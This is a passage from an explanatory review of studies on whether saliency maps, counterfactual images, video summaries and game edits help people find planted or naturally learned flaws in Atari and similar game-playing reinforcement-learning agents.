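These agents are better matched than the two Space Invaders agents, which differed in training time as well as in the mask. But the researchers knew less about what the overfit agent relied on, because adding a useful hint doesn't guarantee that the network uses only the hint. The saliency maps also highlighted the ball in some frames. Scrambling the hints during play and measuring how far the score fell would have shown how much the agent depended on them.

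#### How the saliency maps work

The method blurs one spot of the frame at a time. Let *I* be the current frame, *A*(*I*) a blurred copy of it, and *M*(*i*, *j*) a soft round mask centred on the pixel at (*i*, *j*), with values that fall towards 0 away from the centre. The altered frame is

Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*(*i*, *j*)) + *A*(*I*) ⊙ *M*(*i*, *j*)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred around the chosen spot and unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that spot is

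*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖πᵤ(*I*) − πᵤ(Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*))‖²

Here πᵤ stands for the network's raw action scores, before it converts them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that the raw scores gave sharper maps. A second map uses the critic's estimate of future reward instead of the action scores.

Blurring makes an object's position uncertain without adding anything new to the picture, whereas covering the spot with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. To save time, the researchers calculated saliency only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 altered copies of each 80 by 80 frame.

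With the blind Space Invaders agent, the map could light up around the cannon even though the agent can't see it, because the blur extends beyond the hidden strip. The strip is ten rows high, and the mask *M* has a standard deviation of five pixels. If *M* peaks at 1, a blur centred in the middle of the strip still has a weight of about 0.6 at the strip's upper edge, so it also smears whatever lies just above the cannon. A method can be good at finding a cue that an agent relies on but less good at showing that the agent ignores an object.

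#### What the students noticed

Thirty-one students watched a control agent and an overfit agent play Breakout, first in plain videos and then in the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

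The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. McNemar's exact test gives a *p*-value between 0.016 and 0.26, depending on how many people switched in each direction, and it is below 0.05 only if at most one person switched away from the right answer. Also, no group watched the plain videos twice. The evidence that saliency maps helped people pick the sound agent is therefore weaker than the evidence for CSE in the cannon experiment.

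The evidence on diagnosis is stronger. The 31 students were asked what the overfit agent mainly used to make decisions. After watching the plain video, 21 said the ball, but after seeing the saliency maps, 21 said the hint pixels.

In the cannon experiment, more people picked out the flawed agent than could say what was wrong with it. Here the reverse was true, and at least three students who named the hint pixels did not choose the control agent as more robust. The difference is probably due to what viewers had to work out for themselves. A saliency map highlights the hint pixels, but the viewer still has to decide that relying on them is a weakness. Someone who doesn't know what the green dots are for might think a clever agent would use them. Participants in the cannon experiment already knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, but they had to notice that something never happened across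 many images.

### Flaws that show in play

The cannon and the hint pixels are unusual because they leave an agent's play looking normal. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws that greatly changed how well their agents played. They used a version of Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log, to reach lily pads on the far side. A faster level begins when two frogs have arrived.

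Their agents don't see the whole screen. In each of four directions, an agent detects at most one thing, such as a car, a log or water. The researchers tuned the "optimised" agent to notice cars at a moderate distance. The "high-vision" agent notices them from more than twice as far away, to imitate a badly calibrated sensor. The "fear-water" agent sees as well as the optimised one but loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lose 200. Reaching a lily pad earns 5,000. The researchers also gave the fear-water agent lower initial expectations of reward, so it had less reason to explore.

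| Agent | Average level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

These figures cover 2,000 test games per agent. The high-vision agent is more cautious on the road, so cars hit it less often, but it runs out of moves. This is probably because it registers only whether there is a car in a given direction, and if it can see far enough, there nearly always is one. The fear-water agent crosses the road but never jumps onto a log, so it never finishes a level.

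Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know whether short video summaries give people a correct idea of what each of these agents can and can't do, not just which agent is best, which a table of scores would show. They removed the level, points and remaining lives from the videos so viewers had to judge from the play.

#### Eleven ways to choose the clips

Their program picks out moments using statistics from the agent's experience. It can choose situations that the agent met often or rarely, or in which the agent's choice of action was predictable or unpredictable. It can also choose high points, which the agent rates at least as highly as anything that could follow, and low points, which it rates no higher than anything that could follow. Six kinds of summary each used one type of moment, three combined opposite types, one showed a clip of every type, and the last was a single continuous sequence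 from a low point to a high point. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds.

The researchers recruited 82 people online and left out five who did badly on a quiz about the game or rushed through the survey. Each of the remaining 77 saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so participants would think they were watching humans. For each player, participants said where it spent its time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

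Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the agents' real performance, using a measure that runs from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete mismatch). The next table shows how well people judged the three agents relative to one another. For "needs help", the researchers used the number of lives lost per game as the correct answer.

| Moments in the summary | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
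|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of every type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Single sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who watched clips of frequent moments could judge almost perfectly which agents could reach advanced levels, but they judged poorly which ones needed help. Clips of infrequent moments had the reverse effect, and a combination of the two worked well for both questions. Every clip was a real recording, so the misleading impressions came entirely from the choice of clips.

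More variety did not always help, as the summary with one clip of every type gave poor results and left people least confident in their answers. The researchers suspect that the mixture was confusing, and that clips of rare and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. People were most confident after seeing the single sequence, and their answers were also fairly accurate.

A summary can also work for one agent and fail for another. When people said where each agent needed practice, the summary of infrequent moments scored 0.00 for the optimised agent and 0.75 for the high-vision agent. For the fear-water agent, no summary scored above 0.44 on this question.

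Part of that last result may come from the scoring. The researchers assumed that an agent needed practice in the places where it died, even though they knew exactly what they had changed in the fear-water agent. That agent never went into the river, so it never died there. A participant who understood the flaw and answered "the river" would therefore have moved the score away from the supposedly correct answer.

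Researchers can let viewers choose clips instead of trying to find the best selection for them. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that finds clips matching a user's description of behaviour, such as a car starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 4. They planted a fault in a driving agent by handing control to a second trained agent whenever a certain event occurred. People with some background in AI identified faulty behaviour better with this tool than with a fixed video summary, but only 13 took part, eight with the tool and five with the summary. The tool suits this kind of fault because a viewer who suspects a trigger can ask for more examples of it, while a fixed summary may not contain the trigger at all.

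### Ranking many damaged agents

Training a convincing flawed agent takes a lot of work, as the four failed designs for Space Invaders showed. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, including Olson, 2022) describes a way to produce flawed agents in seconds. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately put small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

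To make a mutant, the researchers copied a trained network and added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to the weights in one layer. The standard deviation of the noise controls how much damage it does. They used four noise levels on each of six layers, which gave them 24 mutants without any further training.

The agents played a variant of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, in which the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers chose five mutants of varying strength to rank alongside the undamaged agent. They had every pair play 1,000 games to establish the true ranking.

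| True rank | Noise added | Tournament wins out of 5,000 | Wins against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

Ten participants each had up to two hours to rank the six agents. They chose which agents should play each other, stepped through the games and looked at three kinds of chart, which showed an agent's ratings of the squares arranged by time, by position on the board or from best to worst.

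#### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues define the resolution of an explanation much like that of a microscope, which is the smallest distance at which an observer can still see two points as separate. A low-resolution explanation lets people tell a beginner from an expert, and a high-resolution one also lets them tell apart two agents of nearly equal skill.

They measure it by how far people's rankings are from the truth:

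ranking loss = Σ |rank given by the participant − true rank|, added up over all the agents

A perfect ranking has a loss of 0. They also counted how many agents each participant put in exactly the right place. There are 720 ways to order six agents, so a good ranking is much harder to get by luck than a correct choice between two.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. If everyone had guessed, the chance of exactly two perfect rankings would have been about 1 in 11,500. The average loss was 3.8, whereas random rankings would average 11.7. Of the 31 misplacements, 23 were off by only one place.

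Seven participants placed the best agent correctly, and seven placed the worst correctly. The agents ranked third and fourth were the hardest to place, which is understandable because the third beat the fourth only 526 times in 1,000. The true order also depends on the opponents. The fifth-ranked agent did worse than the fourth in the tournament but beat the random player more often.

It is less clear whether the charts helped participants rank the agents. They could see who won each game, and there was no comparison group without the charts. The four who quickly watched many games put an average of 4.25 agents in the right place, and both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied fewer games carefully averaged two. The faster group often answered "nothing" when asked what in the explanation had helped them. They may have based their rankings more on who won than on the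 explanations.

The researchers included a sample calculation comparing the charts, which they presented only as a demonstration. Participants had chosen which charts to use, and some combinations had only one user. A real measurement would assign people to different charts and show one group only the games.

The cannon experiment used only one pair of agents. Mutants could help with this weakness, because researchers could easily produce dozens and check whether an explanation works on all of them. But while participants can rank mutants, they would find them hard to diagnose, because a flaw like "noise in layer 4" doesn't describe anything visible in the game.

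Random noise is also unlike most real faults. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that mutants may represent random errors better than the systematic errors typical of machine learning. A mutant cannot adapt to its flaw during training, as the blind Space Invaders agent could, so the flaw tends to show in its results.

### Agents that want different things

An agent can also work perfectly and still pursue a goal its user doesn't want. Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images help people understand differences in agents' goals. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the game's normal rewards, under which eating blue ghosts earns the most points. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned points for every step in which the ghosts did not catch it.

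Ninety people recruited online took part, in three equal groups. All participants saw five frames for each agent and the action it took in each. One group saw only these. For each frame, the second group also saw a counterfactual image made with CSE, and the third saw one made with GANterfactual-RL. A slider faded the real frame into the counterfactual.

Participants then chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward favoured and no other, though also choosing Pac-Man did not affect the score. The maximum score across the three agents was 3.

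| Group | People analysed | Average score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.80 | 27% |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 | 39% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | 55% |

Someone who picked one object at random for each agent, excluding Pac-Man, would average 0.6, so people who saw no counterfactual images did only slightly better than guessing. The GANterfactual-RL group did clearly better than the group without counterfactual images (*p* = 0.001) and better than the CSE group (*p* = 0.038).

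The researchers expected CSE to mislead people, because its images rarely made the Pac-Man agents take the intended action. They therefore tested whether the group without images scored higher than the CSE group, and got *p* = 0.953. Testing for a difference in either direction would give roughly 0.09. The CSE images did not appear to mislead people, but the evidence that they helped is weak.

The researchers also excluded anyone who did not look at the counterfactual images for one of the agents, which could remove careless participants only from the two groups that had such images. The analysis left out seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and none in the group without images. This can't explain the whole advantage, because the GANterfactual-RL group's average would still have been 1.27 if all seven had been included with scores of zero.

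The scoring is also more lenient than the phrase "understanding the strategy" suggests. A participant who chose "ghosts" for the agent that avoids ghosts got the point even if they thought the agent was chasing the ghosts.

#### From understanding to choosing

Participants next saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, first with the goal of earning the most points and then with the goal of surviving longest. The counterfactual images did not significantly affect these choices, although one kind had helped participants name the important objects.

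Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to understand the game as well as the agent. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more points. But the agent that avoided ghosts survived by far the longest and scored the least, because eating blue ghosts earns so many points. A participant could therefore understand that one agent avoids ghosts and another hunts them, and still choose the wrong one.

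The images did not make people more satisfied either. On a scale from 1 to 5, people without counterfactual images rated their satisfaction at 3.77 after the first task, compared with 3.20 in the CSE group. The researchers tested whether the GANterfactual-RL group was more satisfied than the group without images and got *p* = 0.996. A result so close to 1 means the difference ran strongly in the other direction, so the GANterfactual-RL group, which understood the agents best, was probably less satisfied than the group without images, which understood them least. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images.

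#### Naming the goal

In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each type of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer. In the next table, an answer is confident if the participant rated it "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct, all answers | Confident answers | Correct, confident answers |
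|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People were confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, but those answers were right no more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Confidence was an even worse guide to accuracy with the stated next action. With the training videos, more confident answers were generally more accurate, but more than 40 percent of confident answers were still wrong.

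The individual results for saliency maps also look like guesswork. Sixty-seven people got at least one of the four questions right, and five got three or more. If all 100 had guessed, the expected numbers would have been 68 and five. With the training videos, 44 people got three or more right.

Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the reward forecasts, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time but did little better than chance on the other three. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign alone. Similarly, in the cannon test, people could identify the flawed agent from one object that never changed. In both cases, they could get the right answer without a general understanding of the agent.

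With the stated next action, people recognised the surviving agent 46.5 percent of the time, but much of this apparent success came from a preference for answering "survive". They chose it in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of the cases in which it was wrong.

The training videos worked best for the agent that ate pills and ghosts, at 69.3 percent, and worst for the one that ate dots, at 40.5 percent. People often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts. Since agents with different goals behave differently, the videos may have helped simply by showing them playing. No group watched ordinary recordings, so the experiment can't show whether the method helped more than just watching the agents play.

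### Why a missing object is easier to find than a goal

Researchers have now tested each of three types of explanation in two ways, by asking people to find out what an agent relied on or couldn't see, and by asking them to find out what it was trying to do.

| Explanation | What the agent uses or can't see | What the agent is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 68% named the hint pixels | 22.5% named the goal (chance: 25%) |
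| CSE images | 60% picked the flawed agent and named the cannon (chance: 12.5%) | 39% of possible points (27% without images) |
| Recorded play | 17% picked the flawed agent and named the cannon, from single frames (chance: 12.5%) | 53% named the goal, from videos (chance: 25%) |

The hint-pixel result agrees with the cannon result. In both experiments, people watched two agents whose play looked much the same, and an explanation then helped most of them say what was wrong. Saliency maps and CSE images worked well in those tests but helped much less when people had to work out an agent's goal. Recorded play helped more with goals than with flaws, so a ranking of methods from the cannon test could be the wrong way round for someone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve.

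The same object can matter to two agents for opposite reasons. An agent whose goal is to survive has to keep track of the ghosts, and so does one whose goal is to lose a life. A correct saliency map could highlight the nearest ghost for both, and the viewer would still not know whether the agent was approaching it or running away. A video of the next few seconds would show which, but it would do little to reveal the blind Space Invaders agent's defect.

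Counterfactual images can in principle show whether an agent seeks or avoids an object, as well as whether the object affects its behavior. For example, removing a ghost can show that the agent was avoiding it. This inference depends on the agent taking the intended action in the altered frame, but success in the cannon test did not. In the Pac-Man study, GANterfactual-RL's images produced the intended action more often than CSE's, and people learned more from them. This fits the idea that such accuracy matters more when people are trying to identify an agent's goals, although the two sets of images also differed in quality and in how much of the frame they changed.

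The studies in the table are only roughly comparable. Students in the hint-pixel study watched whole videos with moving saliency maps, while participants in the goal study saw single frames with maps from a different algorithm. The cannon experiment gave participants 20 frames, coloured highlights and a chart of their own answers. The Pac-Man study gave participants five frames per agent and a slider. Some of the drop for CSE may come from participants having less material and less help combining it.

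Rachum and colleagues point out that none of the earlier studies they review, including the Frogger and Space Invaders experiments, directly compares explanation methods on a controlled set of malfunctions. A fairer comparison would plant both kinds of flaw in one game. Researchers could train one Pac-Man agent that can't see the ghosts and another that sees them but earns points for being caught. They could then show people the same number of images or clips from each method and ask what the agent can't see and what it is trying to do.

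## Flaws that nobody planted

Agents also develop defects during ordinary training. Researchers don't know in advance what these are, so when an explanation seems to reveal one, they need another experiment to check whether it is real.

### What saliency maps suggested in 2018

Greydanus and colleagues also examined agents trained in the usual way, without hint pixels. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The researchers concluded that the agent was instead playing a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent is predictable.

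The maps don't prove that the agent ignored the ball. The method blurs one spot in the current frame, and this agent had a memory, so it could still have used earlier frames to locate the ball. Some other object, like the one that later work on Pong found, might also have revealed the ball's position, in which case blurring the ball alone would change little.

The group also used saliency maps to debug agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared of dots, as a stand-in for their own position, while ignoring the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car.

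The missing penalty is a fact about the game's rewards and doesn't depend on the maps. It may not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since an agent that loses a life also loses the chance to eat more dots later. The idea about corridors is easy to test by putting the dots back and seeing whether the agent loses its way, but the researchers report no such experiment.

### Testing the claims by editing the game

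Atrey and colleagues found the 46 claims by searching 90 papers. Nobody had backed 43 of them, including the Pong claims, with further experiments. Some claims would be hard to test. One paper said that an agent playing Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

One of the three tested claims concerned a Space Invaders agent. Saliency maps suggested that the agent had a strong habit of shooting from the far left, which helped it clear a triangle of aliens. When the researchers turned the triangle around, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

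Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which researchers can set each object's position directly. Besides moving the Breakout tunnel, they tested two claims about Amidar, a game in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies.

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Perhaps the agent had memorised a route and was using the score to keep its place. The researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero now and then, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed, typically because it died early, and fell most when the displayed numbers jumped around. But the highlighting on the score hardly changed. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but didn't show which changes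 to it would harm the agent's play.

This looks like a real flaw that nobody planted, since a player shouldn't need the score to choose a path. The map suggested the flaw, and the experiment confirmed that the score affected play.

The other Amidar claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. When the researchers measured brightness with a method that covers whole objects, distance made almost no difference. With the Greydanus group's blurring method, nearer enemies were slightly brighter in recorded play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of the five.

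This result weakens the interpretation of the maps more than it weakens the claim about the agent. The researchers measured how bright the enemies were in the maps, not whether the agent avoided them. An agent could dodge every nearby enemy while the brightness stayed the same. A direct test would put an enemy in the agent's path and record whether it turned away.

#### Why an edited game is better evidence

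The game would never draw a blurred or covered frame, so the network may react to the frame's strangeness. If researchers edit the game itself, it draws the new frame normally and play continues. They can then watch the agent for the next thousand steps and count points or lives, which takes much less interpretation than a coloured patch.

Edits can still mislead if they accidentally change something else that matters, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy, so either could be the cause if the agent's behaviour changes.

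### How faithful are the maps?

In their saliency benchmark, Huber and colleagues compared five methods on agents for four Atari games, including Space Invaders. They first ran the random-parameter check from Adebayo's 2018 work, randomising each network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Maps from the Greydanus group's method changed little after the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes across all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

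They then hid the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The table gives some of the Space Invaders results, where higher is better. The SARFA method looks for pixels specific to the chosen action.

| Ranking of pixels | Frame hidden with black | Frame hidden with random noise |
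|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Covering patches | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Greydanus group's blurring | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.89 |

With black, all three methods beat a random order, and SARFA did so easily. With noise, the random order did best, although the differences were tiny compared with the variation between frames. After the researchers changed how two of the methods altered the frame, those two did slightly better than random order with noise, but no method did well on every measure. Researchers can use a benchmark like this to expose a bad method, but not to find out which objects an agent relied on.

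The explanation method can also affect which clues a viewer sees. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the in-game score as relevant, while the other methods regularly highlighted it. Someone using SARFA might never have suspected that the Amidar agent relied on the score.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a shortcut in Pong that the researchers found by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a small network learns to play from the results. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that ends in an action. For example,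 the agent in a skiing game turns right because a flag is more than 15 pixels away.

In Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of its opponent's and made little use of the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down. The researchers sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

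The tree describes only the SCoBot, so the researchers also tested ordinary networks that play from pixels. Saliency maps for these networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent's scores fell to the level of random play.

A SCoBot trained without any information about the opponent played well in both versions, so the rest of the screen contains enough information to play even when the opponent is invisible.

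The decision tree gave the researchers the idea, but hiding the paddle showed that ordinary networks had the same weakness. The networks' saliency maps would have reassured a viewer. They included the opponent's paddle but couldn't show that the agent was using it instead of the ball.

Others had come close to identifying the problem that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained in a custom version of Pong, and suggests that those facing an opponent that always follows the ball use its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. According to *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), a standard agent learns a kill shot that the built-in opponent can't return, and a small change in the opponent's behaviour can confuse the agent. The Greydanus group had also concluded in 2018 that their agent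 was overfitted to its opponent. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues added a specific cue and a direct test of it.

### Easier games, lower scores

Hiding the paddle creates a screen the agent never saw in training, which could explain some of the collapse. A gentler change keeps everything visible but makes the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game easier, because the opponent is often out of position for the next shot.

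Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to many games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory as it runs. They focused on changes that make a game easier or leave it about as hard, so that a lower score is more likely to come from the agent's reliance on a shortcut than from a harder task.

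As a check, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. The agents, which had trained only on the original games, mostly did worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the type least affected, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

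The table shows scores before and after four changes, for agents trained with three different algorithms.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: barriers move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
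| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, so stopping the cars makes the task trivial. The DQN agent still failed to cross, while IMPALA did slightly better than before. In Pong, DQN and PPO went from near-perfect wins to heavy defeats after the change, but it made little difference to IMPALA. A shortcut found in one agent may therefore be weak or absent in another that plays the same game.

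The Space Invaders result is relevant to the barrier-blind agent that Olson and colleagues discarded, which had apparently learned where the barriers always stand. Such an agent might do badly if the barriers moved. But the DQN agent could see the barriers, and we can't tell from its score whether it had memorised their positions or did badly because they appeared somewhere new in the picture. Researchers could find out by shifting the barriers in the picture the agent receives but not in the game. If the agent uses memorised positions, the shift should not affect its play.

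A fall in score doesn't always mean that an agent relied on a misleading cue. When the researchers removed the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents in this game tend to collect points by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the baby kangaroo, and removing the monkeys removed those points. The result shows that the agent had the wrong goal, but it provides little evidence about what the agent can see.

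Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to show such shortcuts explicitly. That is fair for confirming a shortcut, but researchers still have to decide what to alter. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations across 33 games, and each one tests a guess about what an agent might depend on. The decision tree in Pong was useful because it narrowed the search.

That advantage may shrink as edits become easier to make and test. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites Atari-style games so that researchers can change the rules in the source code and run many tests on graphics processors. If they can test the agent with every object removed or moved in turn, an explanation method should have to find flaws faster than those tests do, or find flaws they miss.

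### Using an explanation to blind an agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reversed the planted-flaw test. They started with an explanation, used it to predict how to make an agent blind, and checked whether the agent failed as predicted.

The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game where the player must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The game generates a new layout for each level, so the agent can't memorise a route. It fails about one level in 200.

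The researchers looked at the third of the network's five image-filtering layers, which produces 32 numbers at each position in the frame. They measured how much each number contributed to the network's estimate of its chance of success, then grouped the contributions into a few patterns with a standard mathematical technique. To find out what a pattern represented, they looked at the pieces of game frames that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

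Each pattern corresponds to a direction *v* in the space of those 32 numbers. To blind the agent to it, they changed the next layer's weights so that the layer ignores anything along that direction. The calculation uses the matrix

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

where *I* leaves its input unchanged and the second term subtracts the part that lies along *v*. If the label "buzzsaw" is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by what it hit.

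| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left the rates of the other failures almost unchanged. The second made collisions with left-moving enemies about 29 times as common without affecting buzzsaw failures. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because general damage to the network should have made both kinds of failure more common.

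The second edit was less precise than the first. Collisions with enemies moving right rose from about 12 to 97 per 10,000 levels. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed to see some of them while they were still moving left.

The last row shows how much of the blindness the explanation accounted for. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12. By this measure, the edit made the agent about 39 percent blind. The researchers tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get much beyond 50 percent without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so the explanation had found only part of the mechanism.

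This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the prediction could easily have failed. It also shows how much of the agent's behaviour an explanation leaves out, which the cannon test can't show. But Hilton and colleagues reported edits for only two patterns, both of which they had found easy to interpret.

The edited agents would not suit a repeat of the Oregon State experiment as they stand, because failing one level in eight would show in their results. One advantage over the Space Invaders pair is that each edited agent has exactly the same training history as the original.

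The method may not work as well on Atari agents. Two of the researchers judged, on average, about 20 percent of the patterns to be interpretable in agents trained on only 100 fixed CoinRun levels, compared with 84 percent in agents trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers suspect that varied training leads networks to form recognisable features, though they call this "highly unproven". Space Invaders offers much less variety, since every game begins with the same formation and barriers.

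### How a natural shortcut differs from a masked cannon

The mask removes every pixel of the cannon in every frame. A shortcut that arises in training is usually less complete. The CoinRun network detects buzzsaws in more than one way, so it can lose one of those ways and still avoid many buzzsaws. An agent may similarly use both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but depend more on one than the other. The question of which object it can't see would then have no correct answer.

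A shortcut may also do no harm until circumstances change. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle plays very well as long as the opponent follows the ball, and its score and style of play may not look suspicious. By contrast, an agent whose cannon is hidden cannot see it in any game, including those that researchers record to make their explanations.

This could be especially troublesome for counterfactual images. CSE's generator learns from recorded play, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height. If someone asks for a frame in which the Pong agent moves up instead of down, the generator will probably move both the ball and the opponent's paddle. A viewer would see the ball move and conclude that the agent was watching it. Searching for a real frame would have the same problem, because hardly any recorded frames show the two far apart. This prediction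 is based on how the methods work, not on experimental results. Researchers could test it by comparing such images with the edited versions of Pong.

The participants in the cannon experiment also had a list of four objects to choose from. Few people would have thought to put the Amidar score, cleared corridors or the exact position of a barrier on such a list. In Pong, a list could include every moving object, but a viewer who correctly ticked the ball and both paddles as things the agent can see would still miss the flaw.

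## From spotting a planted flaw to finding its cause and repairing it

Participants in the cannon experiment had to say which agent was flawed and what it couldn't see. The researchers didn't ask them to find the cause of the flaw or fix it, which a developer would have to do next. Later researchers have designed tests that are closer to that work.

### What made the agent fail?

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify what in an agent's surroundings had made it fail. They built a kitchen in Crafter and trained four agents to make coffee there. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on knowing how coffee is made. The kitchen never changed during training, and the researchers deliberately let the agents overfit to it so that they would fail easily. They then altered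 the kitchen and recorded each agent failing.

The explanations come from a world model, a network that estimates Pr(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Singh and colleagues added a second network that estimates Pr(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ), the probability of each possible earlier state given the action taken and the state that followed. They trained it on the same recorded play in reverse order.

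Suppose the agent walks past the place where it should have collected milk. The forward model predicts the state that collecting the milk would have led to. The reverse model then generates the state that would normally precede that one, which probably has a cow in it. A viewer who compares this picture with the real frame can see that the cow is missing.

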